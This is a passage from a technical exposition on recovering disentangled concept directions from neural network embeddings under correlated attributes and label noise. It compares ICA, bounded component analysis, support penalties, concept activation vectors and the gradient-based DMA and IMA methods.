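$$J = \frac{2}{(1-\rho^2)^2}\left[(v - 2 + 3\rho^2)^2 + 4\rho^2 v\right].$$

$J$ is a convex function of $v$, so its maximum is at $v = 0$ or $v = 1$. At $v = 0$ the directions lie halfway between the sum and the difference, and at $\rho = 0.5$ each is 15 degrees from an attribute. At $v = 1$ they are the sum and the difference. The bracket at $v = 0$ exceeds the bracket at $v = 1$ by $3 - 10\rho^2$, so the pair that maximizes $J$ changes at $\rho = \sqrt{0.3}$, about 0.55.

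| Correlation | Angle between the attributes after whitening | One at a time | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | both exact | both exact |
| 0.3 | 72.5° | one exact, one 17.5° off | each 8.7° off |
| 0.5 | 60° | one exact, one 30° off | each 15° off |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | difference, then sum | sum and difference |

When the correlation is between about 0.45 and 0.63, both pairs are local maxima of $J$, so the result can depend on the starting point. These thresholds depend on the ICA objective. An objective that minimises the plain sum of the kurtoses suits attributes known to be two-valued. It never switches to the sum and difference of the attributes, but its errors still grow with $\rho$.

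Detecting this without knowing the true attributes would be useful. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) average $y_i^2 y_j^2$ for pairs of whitened scores to measure the dependence that ICA leaves in word embeddings. The average is 1 if the scores are independent. Larger values generally went with related meanings, such as 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer.

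For the two attributes at $\rho = 0.5$, the measure gives 1.33 for the pair found together, which is a warning sign, but exactly 1 for the pair found one at a time, even though one of those directions is 30 degrees off. This happens because the score for the exactly recovered attribute always squares to 1, so the average reduces to the variance of the other score, which is also 1. A value of 1 is therefore weak evidence that both attributes have been recovered.

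The requirement that scores be uncorrelated causes all of these errors. Without it, a search for the lowest kurtosis from several starting points would find both attributes, because they are the only minima. This depends on both attributes being two-valued and equally frequent, and isn't true of correlated factors in general. Leemann and colleagues instead use the encoder's gradients, rather than relying only on the distribution of the embeddings.

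### Reading directions from the edges of the cloud

Correlation changes how many images fall at each corner of the cloud but does not move the corners. With the earlier mixture $e_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $e_2 = z_1 - z_2$, red-right objects lie at $(2, 0)$ and blue-right objects at $(0, 2)$. Only colour changes along the edge between them, which has direction $(1, -1)$. Projecting onto the perpendicular direction $(1, 1)$ therefore gives a score, $e_1 + e_2 = 2z_1$, that does not depend on colour. This holds whether blue-right objects make up 25% or 1% of the images.

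*Bounded Component Analysis of Linear Mixtures* (Cruces, 2010) turns this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that the convex hull of the possible factor values is a Cartesian product, meaning a box. Four points at the corners of a square satisfy this. The algorithm minimises the perimeter of the convex hull of a normalised score, which for a real-valued score amounts to minimising its range.

To see why this finds the attributes, take a score $\alpha z_1 + \beta z_2$ with variance 1. If all four combinations occur, its range is $2(|\alpha| + |\beta|)$, and

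$$(|\alpha| + |\beta|)^2 = 1 + 2|\alpha\beta| - 2\rho\alpha\beta.$$

The right-hand side is above 1 unless $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is 0, so only the attributes themselves have the smallest possible range, 2. At $\rho = 0.5$, the sum has a range of 2.31 and the difference has a range of 4.

*A Class of Bounded Component Analysis Algorithms* (2013) searches for all directions at once. It maximizes the ratio of the volume of an ellipsoid that describes the covariance of the scores to the volume of the smallest axis-aligned box that contains them. In the two-attribute example, correlation multiplies this ratio by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ for every choice of $M$, so it doesn't change which $M$ gives the largest ratio. The sum and the difference reach half the ratio of the true attributes, whatever the correlation.

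Other versions fix the set of possible factor values in advance and spread the scores as widely as they can within it. *An Information Maximization Based Blind Source Separation Approach* (Erdogan, 2022) tested one on 10,000 samples of five correlated sources mixed into eight noisy signals. As the correlation rose, ICA separated the sources less well, while Erdogan's method got only slightly worse. *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation* (2026) uses the same kind of criterion and also fixes the set in advance. For embeddings, this means deciding, for example, that every factor lies between $-1$ and $1$.

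*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves a more general result that doesn't need a known set. Two factors have independent support if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, however rarely, so even strongly dependent factors can have it. If every pair of factors has independent support, and each factor is bounded and takes a continuous range of values near its extremes, an invertible linear mixture of the factors can be undone up to order, scale and shift.

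That theorem does not cover strictly two-valued attributes, but a counting argument handles the case of two of them. A score that blends both attributes takes at least three different values, and any other useful score takes at least two. If every pair of score values occurs, there must be at least six different points. Two two-valued attributes give only four, so neither score can be a blend.

This requires the mixing to be linear. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) restates a theorem from Wang and Jordan's *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) that independent support identifies a representation up to the order of its coordinates and a separate transformation of each one, even when the maps are only continuous. A simple counterexample is a twist that rotates the points near the centre of a square and leaves its edges in place. It preserves the square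 and all the information but mixes the factors. If a classifier has stored the factors non-linearly, the cloud can therefore have the expected outline even though the scores are blends of the factors.

How well the outline of the support identifies the factors also depends on its symmetry. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions about how factors generate the data, knowing the support determines the factors up to the support's rigid symmetries. Flipping a square or swapping its axes changes only the sign and order of the factors. But any two classes can be swapped in a simplex of equally spaced class means, so using its edges does not resolve the ambiguity that complete collapse created for ICA.

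### Hausdorff factorised support

Roth and colleagues build independent support into training. For each pair of scores, they form every combination of observed values and find the one that lies furthest from any real embedding:

$$\hat d = \sum_{i<j} \; \max_{a, b} \; \min_n \left\lVert (a, b) - (\hat z_{n,i}, \hat z_{n,j}) \right\rVert.$$

Here $a$ runs over the observed values of score $i$, $b$ over those of score $j$, and $n$ over the images in a batch. The inner part is a Hausdorff distance between two sets. This distance is 0 for the true attributes at any correlation below 1, because all four combinations occur. It is 2 for $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, because the combination $(2, 2)$ never occurs and the nearest embeddings are 2 away.

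They added this penalty to autoencoders and compared them with a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose own penalty pushes its coordinates towards independence. The table shows median DCI on Shapes3D after training on correlated pictures and testing on uncorrelated ones.

| Correlation in training | β-VAE | Support penalty alone | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One pair of factors | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
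| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One factor with all others | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The support penalty helped, but correlation still lowered the models' scores. The penalty also raised the score when no factors were correlated, so part of the gain must have another cause. On photographs of a robot arm, the best score was only 0.33 without correlation and 0.16 when one factor correlated with all the others. Roth and colleagues tuned each method's settings by grid search, which is harder to do well when the true factors are unknown.

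These models were trained with the penalty, so their results don't measure how well it would work on a classifier that has already been trained. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* comes closer to that case, because it first trains an autoencoder and then looks for an invertible matrix that minimises the same kind of distance between the joint support and the product of the separate supports. The second step needs only embeddings, so one could run it on a classifier's.

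### Missing combinations and outliers

All these methods need the rare combinations to be present. If red objects never face left, the cloud has three corners instead of four and forms a triangle. Both attributes change along the side that joins blue-left to red-right, but that side can't be identified from the triangle's shape. At $\rho = 0.99$, each rare combination makes up 0.25% of the images, and a sample of 1,000 images has an 8% chance of missing any given one.

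Recovery can tolerate more missing combinations when the factors are graded. Erdogan's condition requires, among other things, that the convex hull of the samples contain the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the prescribed set. For a square from $-1$ to $1$ in both directions, this ellipsoid is the unit circle. The samples can meet this requirement even if they leave a triangle empty at each corner, with sides of up to about 0.59 along the edges of the square. Erdogan attributes the slight decline under strong correlation to samples failing the condition more often.

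Label noise can mislead the range criterion because the range depends only on the most extreme embeddings, while ICA averages over all of them. Suppose training on a wrong label moves a single blue, right-facing object to an orientation of 1.4. The range of orientation grows from 2 to 2.4, but the range of the sum stays at 2.31 when $\rho = 0.5$. Because of that one image, the criterion now selects the sum instead of the true attribute. Cruces reports good results when the signal is strong relative to the noise, but a network that has memorised many wrong labels may not meet that condition.

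One defence against wrong labels is to use averages in place of extremes, but this can remove much of the benefit. When Roth and colleagues replaced the maximum in their penalty with a mean, DCI fell from 0.77 to 0.61 without correlation and from 0.56 to 0.34 with one correlated pair. They used clean simulated images, so the comparison doesn't show which version would do better with wrong labels. Discarding the most isolated embeddings is also risky, because under strong correlation they may represent the rare attribute combinations that the method depends on.

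Boundary noise affects the outline of the embeddings less directly. If it makes the embedding encode graded factors, the outline depends on how those factors are distributed. Uniformly distributed factors still fill a box, but Gaussian factors form a distribution with no edges.

### Concept vectors fitted with labels

If people have marked which images show a concept, there is no need to guess from the shape of the cloud. A concept activation vector is a direction fitted to such labels. Write $t_n = +1$ if image $n$ shows the concept and $-1$ if it doesn't. A common approach predicts the label from the embedding by minimising

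$$\sum_n (t_n - w \cdot e_n - b)^2 + \lVert w \rVert^2$$

and uses $w$ as the concept vector. Support vector machines and logistic regression serve the same purpose. Pattern-based vectors reverse the prediction and minimise

$$\sum_n \lVert e_n - t_n w - b \rVert^2,$$

where $b$ is now a vector. The solution is half the difference between the average embedding with the concept and the average without it.

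The predictive vector and the pattern-based vector can differ a great deal. Suppose that $e_1 = t + u$ and $e_2 = u$, where $t$ is the concept and $u$ is noise unrelated to it. The best predictor of $t$ is $e_1 - e_2$, so the predictive vector points along $(1, -1)$. The concept changes only $e_1$, so the pattern-based vector is $(1, 0)$. The pattern-based vector is the right choice for adding the concept to an embedding, while the predictive vector gives a less noisy score for the concept.

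Correlation affects them differently too. Suppose the encoder stores orientation and colour along perpendicular unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$. People who face right in the data, so to speak, are also mostly red, so the average difference between right and left includes some colour. The pattern-based vectors are

$$d_1 + \rho d_2 \quad \text{and} \quad d_2 + \rho d_1,$$

with a cosine of $2\rho/(1+\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.5$ this is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees between concepts that the encoder stores at 90. Used as scores, they give $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $0.5z_1 + z_2$, the pair that had a DCI of only 0.08 in the earlier table. With enough clean data, the predictive vectors would be exactly $d_1$ and $d_2$. They start to blend once the embedding is noisy. If each coordinate has noise with a variance of 0.5, the vector for orientation gives colour a fifth of orientation's weight.

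In CelebA, the attributes "beard" and "necktie" often appear together in pictures of men. The average difference between the embeddings of bearded and beardless people therefore also includes the other differences between those groups, such as their clothes. Erogullari and colleagues fitted pattern-based vectors for all 40 attributes and found groups of attributes with similar directions, which matched the correlations in the data. One such group was high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth.

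### Forcing the vectors apart

To separate such vectors, Erogullari and colleagues fit them all together and penalise any that aren't perpendicular. If the rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The first term is the pattern-based loss, and the second is the sum of the squared cosines between different vectors. A variant gives chosen pairs a larger or smaller penalty.

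Erogullari and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and ResNet18 networks, using CelebA and FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes. In FunnyBirds, they made each beak type appear with a particular tail type 70% of the time. After 300 epochs, the vectors were almost exactly perpendicular. To check that the vectors still matched their concepts, they used AUROC, the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it. Average AUROC changed little, but it rose for some concepts and fell for others. On VGG16, it rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". In a separate test on CelebA, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 worked well, while much larger values produced perpendicular vectors that no longer matched the concepts.

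Because the attributes in these images were correlated, AUROC is weak evidence of whether a vector is clean. The timestamp experiment is better evidence. Half of the images with a timestamp also had a white box, compared with 10% of the others. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the network's activity made the network only slightly more robust to added timestamps and clearly reduced its accuracy on clean images. Removing the perpendicular vector instead left the network performing well on both kinds of image. In a different, image-generating model, adding the ordinary "necktie" vector also produced moustaches and glasses, while adding the perpendicular one mostly did not.

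These comparisons all use pattern-based vectors as the baseline. Correlation blends these vectors even when the encoder keeps the concepts perpendicular. Predictive vectors might have been less entangled to begin with.

Perpendicular vectors are the right target only if the encoder stores the concepts in perpendicular directions. In the example above it does, and the closest perpendicular pair to the two blended vectors is exactly $d_1$ and $d_2$. But if $d_1$ and $d_2$ were 60 degrees apart, the vectors for adding a concept should also be 60 degrees apart, and the vectors for scoring one concept without responding to the other should be 120 degrees apart. A perpendicular pair would be at least partly wrong for either purpose, much as ICA's directions were after whitening. As with PCA, cross-entropy training gives little reason to expect the concept directions to be perpendicular.

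Some concepts are also related by definition. CelebA includes "no beard", "goatee" and "5 o'clock shadow", and adding a goatee should lower the score for "no beard". If the penalty targets the most similar pairs, as Erogullari and colleagues suggest, it will push hardest on pairs like these as well as on accidental ones like beard and necktie. Someone has to decide which correlations are accidental, because that can't be determined from the angles alone.

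When every image has labels for both concepts, fitting them in a single regression avoids the assumption. Minimising

$$\sum_n \lVert e_n - t_{n,1} v_1 - t_{n,2} v_2 - b \rVert^2$$

returns $v_1 = d_1$ and $v_2 = d_2$ at any angle and any correlation short of $\pm 1$, if the embedding is linear in the attributes. Choosing equally many examples of all four combinations has the same effect. Both approaches need enough rare combinations, just as the support-based methods do, and neither can account for a correlated attribute that nobody has labelled.

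### Errors in the concept labels

If annotators flip each concept label with probability $q$, a pattern-based vector fitted on its own shrinks to $1 - 2q$ times its original length but keeps its direction. Boundary noise also shrinks the vector without changing its direction if the errors depend only on the concept's own factor and the average of the other factor rises in proportion to it. In both cases, label noise leaves the blend caused by correlation in place and increases the number of examples needed to estimate the vector precisely.

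Joint regression needs more care, because errors in one concept's labels can distort the vector of a correlated concept. Suppose 10% of the orientation labels are flipped at random, the colour labels are all correct and $\rho = 0.5$. The orientation vector keeps its direction, but the colour vector becomes $d_2 + 0.21d_1$, because the regression attributes part of orientation's effect to colour when the orientation labels are unreliable. With balanced examples, $\rho$ is 0 and the $d_1$ term disappears.

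Mistakes that depend on another attribute are worse. An annotator who can't see a chin clearly may guess "beard" because the person is wearing a necktie. If 10% of the beard labels depend only on whether the person wears a necktie, even balanced examples give a beard vector proportional to $0.9d_1 + 0.1d_2$, where $d_1$ now stands for beard and $d_2$ for necktie. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of this blend more precise. Relabelling a sample of the rare combinations, such as beards without neckties, would help more, because those are the cases where such guesses are wrong.

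## Using the encoder's gradients

PCA, ICA and the methods that use the edges of the embedding cloud all depend on the distribution of the embeddings. Leemann and colleagues propose two methods that require no assumptions about how often factor values occur together. Both use information about which pixels affect each concept's score. If one concept's score changes only with the floor pixels and another's only with the wall pixels, they are different concepts, even if red floors nearly always occur with red walls.

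### Two Jacobians

Suppose $K$ factors generate an image with $L$ pixel values. The generator's Jacobian $J_g(z)$ has an entry $\partial x_l / \partial z_k$ for each pixel $l$ and factor $k$. Its $k$-th column shows how each pixel changes when factor $k$ increases slightly, with zeros for pixels that stay the same. The encoder's Jacobian $J_f(x)$ has entries $\partial e_i / \partial x_l$, and its $i$-th row shows how strongly embedding coordinate $i$ responds to each pixel. The concept scores are $Me$, so their gradients are the rows of $MJ_f$. Backpropagation can compute $J_f$ for any trained network, but $J_g$ is unavailable because $g$ is unknown.

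A generator has disjoint mechanisms if every pixel responds to at most one factor. For any two factors $j \neq k$, this means

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial z_j}\right| \left|\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial z_k}\right| = 0.$$

It has independent mechanisms if the changes are merely orthogonal:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial x_l}{\partial z_j} \frac{\partial x_l}{\partial z_k} = 0.$$

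Suppose one factor brightens two pixels equally, while another brightens the first and darkens the second by the same amount. Both factors affect both pixels, so the mechanisms aren't disjoint, but they are independent because $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 0$. The assumed property must hold for every $z$, but a factor can control different pixels in different images, as when an object moves.

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) looks for concept directions whose gradients touch different pixels, and independent mechanism analysis (IMA) looks for directions whose gradients are orthogonal. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) introduced the orthogonality condition to restrict the generator in non-linear ICA. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extended that work to data with more measurements than factors, such as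 images. Leemann and colleagues apply the condition to an already trained encoder.

### Faithful encoders

To infer anything about the generator from the encoder, we must assume that the encoder's gradients reflect the generator. Leemann and colleagues call an encoder faithful if it meets two conditions. First, the factors must be linear in the embedding, $f(g(z)) = Dz$ with $D$ invertible. Second, the encoder must be insensitive to any change that no factor could cause, such as a small amount of camera noise, so that $J_f v = 0$ for every $v$ orthogonal to all the columns of $J_g$.

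By the chain rule, the first condition implies $J_f J_g = D$. If the columns of $J_g$ are orthogonal, only one matrix satisfies both conditions:

$$J_f = D \, \Gamma^{-1} J_g^\top, \qquad \Gamma = J_g^\top J_g.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of the squared lengths of the columns of $J_g$. Multiplying by $D^{-1}$ unmixes the factors and gives $D^{-1}J_f = \Gamma^{-1}J_g^\top$, so each row of the unmixed encoder Jacobian is a rescaled column of the generator's. A concept that follows a single factor therefore responds to exactly the pixels that factor changes.

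### Disjoint gradients

The DMA theorem states that if the generator has disjoint mechanisms, the encoder is faithful, and an invertible $M$ makes the rows of $MJ_f$ disjoint for even one image, then $Me = PSz$, so the concepts are the true factors up to order and scale.

To prove this, let $M = ED^{-1}$, so that $E$ describes how the concepts still mix the factors. Suppose a row of $E$ has non-zero weights for two factors. Because $E$ is invertible, some other row also has a non-zero weight for at least one of them. The concepts for these two rows then both respond to that factor's pixels, and no other factor affects those pixels to cancel the response. Their gradients therefore overlap, which contradicts the assumption, so each row of $E$ has exactly one non-zero weight.

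The proof also leads to a formula. When each pixel belongs to one factor, each non-zero column of $J_f$ is a multiple of one column of $D$. Any $K$ linearly independent columns of $J_f$ therefore contain all of $D$, apart from order and scale, and inverting them gives $M$. Take an embedding with two coordinates and an image with four pixels:

$$J_f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

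Columns 1 and 2 are parallel, so they belong to the same factor and can't be used together. Columns 1 and 3 are independent, and inverting them gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac16 & -\tfrac16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad MJ_f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first concept responds only to pixels 1 and 2, and the second only to pixels 3 and 4. If the embedding is the earlier two-factor one, with $e_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $e_2 = z_1 - z_2$, the scores are $z_1$ and $z_2/3$, which separate orientation and colour again. The calculation used a single image, so it needed no examples of rare combinations.

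Correlated attributes can still cause problems if they leave some combinations rare in the encoder's training data. For example, an encoder trained on very few red objects facing left may not be faithful, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Orthogonal gradients and the divided sky

Orthogonality in one image isn't enough to identify the factors. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the two true concepts, which are orthogonal, and consider two blends with gradients $\alpha a + \beta b$ and $\gamma a + \delta b$. Their dot product is

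$$\alpha\gamma \lVert a \rVert^2 + \beta\delta \lVert b \rVert^2.$$

If $a$ and $b$ have the same length, the sum and the difference of the concepts also have orthogonal gradients. But if the ratio of $\lVert a \rVert^2$ to $\lVert b \rVert^2$ is different in a second image, the dot product can be zero in both images only if $\alpha\gamma = 0$ and $\beta\delta = 0$. Since the two blends can't be copies of each other, each must depend on just one factor.

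The IMA theorem generalises this to $K$ factors. It requires an invertible $M$ that makes the gradients orthogonal in two images, $x_a$ and $x_b$. The ratio of a concept's squared gradient length in $x_b$ to that in $x_a$ must also be different for every concept, a condition called non-equal magnitude ratios (NEMR). After rescaling, the first image leaves only a rotation undetermined. The second image removes this ambiguity by the same argument as in the PCA proof, with unequal ratios in place of unequal variances.

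Leemann and colleagues illustrate the need for NEMR with a sky that two factors divide into a left and a right half. If both halves always respond equally strongly, they argue, one could just as well divide the sky into an upper and a lower half. The example shows how the choice of factors can be arbitrary, but it doesn't quite fit the theorem, because no weighted sum of "left sky" and "right sky" gives "upper sky". IMA would instead confuse the two halves with their sum and difference, which are the brightness of the whole sky and the contrast between left and right. DMA would reject those because both involve every pixel of the sky.

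IMA also has a closed-form solution. Let $\Sigma_a = J_f(x_a)J_f(x_a)^\top$ and $\Sigma_b = J_f(x_b)J_f(x_b)^\top$. A Cholesky decomposition gives a matrix $U$ with $U\Sigma_a U^\top = I$, and the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of $U\Sigma_b U^\top$. The solution is then $M = V^\top U$. This resembles whitening followed by PCA, except that it whitens the gradients of one image and uses a second image to find the rotation.

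### Learning the directions from many images

Real gradients are noisy, and the closed forms depend on very few of them. If we add a fifth pixel to the example, in the background, a faithful encoder should not respond to it, but this one does, with a column of $(1, 0.5)$. Inverting columns 1 and 5 gives scores of $z_1 - 3z_2$ and $4z_2$, so the first concept is now mostly colour.

For trained networks, Leemann and colleagues therefore minimise a loss over many images:

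$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x \left\lVert A(x)A(x)^\top - I \right\rVert_F^2.$$

The matrix $A(x)$ is $MJ_f(x)$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value and each row then scaled to length 1. The diagonal entries of $AA^\top$ are always 1, so the loss is the sum of the squared cosines between different rows, and it is zero only if the gradients are disjoint. Scaling the rows prevents the loss from falling merely because $M$ shrinks. The IMA version leaves out the absolute values.

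In the five-pixel example, the correct directions have a cosine of 0.025, while the wrong ones from columns 1 and 5 have a cosine of 0.97. Minimizing the loss would easily select the correct directions, because the loss uses every pixel.

The algorithm computes the Jacobians once and keeps them fixed. It starts with $M$ as the identity matrix, so the initial concepts are the embedding's own coordinates, and updates only $M$ by gradient descent.

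On small autoencoder embeddings, Leemann and colleagues report average run times with 20,000 steps of about 1,140 seconds for DMA and 1,017 for IMA, compared with 320 for ICA and 316 for PCA. For a 512-coordinate embedding of a 224 by 224 colour image, $J_f$ has 77 million entries per image. IMA can reduce this to the 512 by 512 matrix $J_fJ_f^\top$, but DMA needs the full Jacobian because it takes absolute values after multiplying by $M$.

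### Tests on bars and autoencoders

Leemann and colleagues first tested the theorems on two sets of synthetic images. They used exact, faithful encoders and mixed the encoders' coordinates with a random matrix. FourBars has three bars that change from black to white and one that moves up and down. Each factor controls its own pixels, but all the gradients have equal magnitudes, so NEMR fails. DMA recovered the factors perfectly, with a DCI of 1, but IMA did not. ColorBar has a single bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position. Its factors share pixels but satisfy orthogonality and NEMR, and only IMA recovered them. These results confirm the theorems but can't show whether trained encoders are faithful.

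A third test added noise to the gradients on a version of FourBars with unequal magnitudes, which both methods can solve. Without noise, both scored above 0.9. The scores fell as the noise grew, and DMA stayed slightly ahead of IMA throughout. Leemann and colleagues suggest this is one reason DMA usually does better on trained networks, even though IMA's assumptions are weaker.

They then trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on three versions of Shapes3D, each with a different pair of correlated factors. DMA had the highest DCI in 11 of the 12 cases. When floor and wall colours were correlated, for example, the scores across all six factors were 0.50 for the coordinates of a β-VAE, 0.57 for ICA, 0.62 for IMA and 0.64 for DMA. On the two correlated factors alone, DMA raised the score from 0.58 to 0.87. Even when limited to 8,000 steps, which made its run time similar to ICA's, DMA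 scored higher than the other approaches in 10 cases, not counting IMA.

Another experiment used Gaussian factors, with a correlation of $\rho$ between floor and wall colour. DMA and IMA scored on average 0.145 higher than the β-VAE's own coordinates up to $\rho = 0.85$, but the advantage disappeared at stronger correlations. Leemann and colleagues think the encoder may have merged the two factors at those correlations.

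Results were weaker on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of a robot arm. No method's DCI exceeded 0.39, and at least one of the gradient methods beat the autoencoder's own coordinates in only 7 of 12 cases. For one kind of autoencoder, both gradient methods lowered the score in every case. The β-VAE that Leemann and colleagues inspected reconstructed the arm and the object only as blurs, so its embedding may have lacked information about them.

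Autoencoders may also suit these methods better than classifiers because they have to encode everything needed to reconstruct the image. Training can also shape an autoencoder's gradients through a term that cross-entropy lacks. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* describes how a standard β-VAE pushes its Jacobian towards orthogonality. Replacing the part responsible with a more flexible one lowered DCI on Shapes3D from 0.53 to 0.18.

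### Attributes that share pixels

Leemann and colleagues also tested a classifier with noisy labels, where DMA outperformed ICA only when the attributes were correlated. A classifier is likely to be difficult for several reasons. The first is that the colour, shape and orientation of one object all change the same pixels. Darkness, the concept behind the misclassified traffic light, changes nearly every pixel in the image, so it can't be disjoint from any other concept.

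Shapes3D satisfies the assumptions only roughly, but floor and wall colour come close to satisfying them fully. Leemann and colleagues examined one autoencoder more closely and found that DMA separated those two colours fairly well, while none of the methods separated shape from size. They attribute this failure to non-linear encoding, which is plausible, but shape and size also affect overlapping parts of the image.

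Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, list shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion as further violations. They prove versions of the theorem that tolerate some overlap. One version lets two factors share pixels if neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's and some technical conditions hold. This helps with two objects that partly hide each other, but not with the colour and size of a plain object, because a small change in size affects only the pixels along the edge, which all respond to colour too. In their experiments, autoencoders with a penalty on shared pixels recovered the factors when the overlap was small, but got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

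IMA allows all factors to affect the same pixels, but only if the changes they cause are exactly orthogonal. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, consider this hard to justify in many cases. Their method also lets every factor affect every pixel, as long as the factors do so in sufficiently different ways. Roughly, each factor must dominate at least one pixel that it brightens and one that it darkens. They train an autoencoder to maximize the volume spanned by the columns of its decoder's Jacobian, while limiting the total influence of all factors on each pixel. This applies the geometry of Erdogan's method for correlated sources to gradients instead of embeddings. They tested it on synthetic data and single-cell gene-activity measurements, so its value for image classifiers is unknown.

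Orthogonality is also much less informative when the factors are not linear in the embedding. If a ball is on a field, moving it north and moving it east are orthogonal changes, but so are moving it away from the centre and moving it around the centre. The assumption $e = Dz$ excludes the second description, because distance and angle aren't linear in the other two coordinates. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* drops this assumption and instead requires that every combination of factor values can occur, along with some technical conditions on the generator. On a rectangular field, every northward position can occur with every eastward one, but the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners, so distance and angle don't meet the requirement. In simulations with 3, 6 or 9 factors, generative models with an orthogonality penalty often came close to perfect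 recovery, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. Those models learned the generator from scratch, which is a different task from finding directions in a trained classifier.

### Flat clusters and noisy gradients

A collapsed classifier conflicts with faithfulness. If $J_fJ_g = D$ for every image, a small turn of a car must move the embedding by the same amount whatever the car's starting angle, but inside a tight cluster the turn barely moves the embedding. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the general problem, known as gradient saturation, in which a feature that matters for the prediction has a near-zero gradient because the function is locally flat.

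Suppose the embedding stores orientation $t$ as $\tanh(10t)$, which is almost a step from $-1$ to 1. Its slope is 10 at the boundary and 0.0018 at $t = 0.5$, about 5,500 times smaller. If every factor goes through a curve like this before the linear mixing, the unmixed gradients shrink but remain nonzero at the same pixels, so DMA would still work with exact gradients. With noisy gradients, the images deep inside the clusters contribute almost only noise, yet they count as much as the images near the boundary because the loss scales every row to length 1.

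Most of the usable signal should therefore come from images near a class boundary. Leemann and colleagues did not test this inference, but related findings support it. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found that training makes networks, including deep image classifiers, stretch the input space along the boundaries. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study training against small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. In their theory for networks with one hidden layer, such training favours classifiers whose gradient is zero at many data points and sparse at those near the boundary.

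If the inference is right, boundary noise in the labels should help gradient-based methods. The ideal score $4t$ from the earlier example has the same slope everywhere, so every image would be informative. It might also help to give more weight to images with large gradients, or to replace the plain gradient with an average over noisy copies of the image or over a path from a reference image, which can cross a boundary. Leemann and colleagues tried both averages on their autoencoders and found no consistent benefit, but that is weak evidence about collapsed classifiers.

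### Responses to changes that no factor causes

The other half of faithfulness, ignoring irrelevant changes, also looks doubtful for ordinary classifiers. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) tested a similar property in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They used an autoencoder to estimate which small changes lead from one natural image to another, then perturbed CIFAR-10 images either along those changes or at right angles to them. A faithful encoder would not respond to the right-angle perturbations, but ResNet18 networks with little or no robustness training responded more strongly to them than to the others.

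These measurements are of the class probabilities, not the embedding, and they depend on how well the autoencoder captures natural images. But the discrepancy is large enough to make exact faithfulness implausible. The extra responses add noise to every row of $J_f$, and where two concepts respond to the same background pixels, DMA's objective favors changing their directions.

Backgrounds can be a problem even when they vary naturally, because the theorems treat everything that varies in the image as one of the $K$ factors and require the embedding to keep all of them. Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's gradients are zero at pixels irrelevant to the label, so a better classifier may keep fewer of the factors. Real networks ignore such pixels only partly. When the researchers added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits, an ordinary ResNet18 was less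 sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and a robustly trained one was much less sensitive.

Robust training may be the most promising remedy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, moderate robust training reduced the response to unnatural changes and left the response to natural ones roughly constant. Lunk and colleagues found that training a ResNet18 against very small adversarial changes gave smaller and sparser gradients at about the usual accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also reports sharper gradient maps after such training, though the maps were sometimes brittle. None of these studies ran DMA or IMA on the resulting networks. Robust training also produces a different network, so any concepts found in it would explain that network's decisions, which may differ from those of the original classifier.

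## A controlled test with noise and correlation together

One experiment on Shapes3D combines boundary noise, correlated attributes and cross-entropy training. Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier on noisy labels and compared five ways of choosing directions in its embedding. They report the results in *Disentangling Embedding Spaces with Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, the preprint of the study that introduced DMA and IMA. ICA scored far higher than the other methods when the attributes were independent. When two attributes were strongly correlated, ICA's score fell by between 37% and 53%, and DMA had the highest average score.

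### Eight classes from four attributes

A decision tree sorts the pictures into eight classes, using three two-way splits for each picture. In the version in Leemann and colleagues' appendix, the tree first separates cylinders from cubes. It then splits the cylinders by orientation (left or right) and object colour (blue or red against yellow or green), and the cubes by floor colour and orientation.

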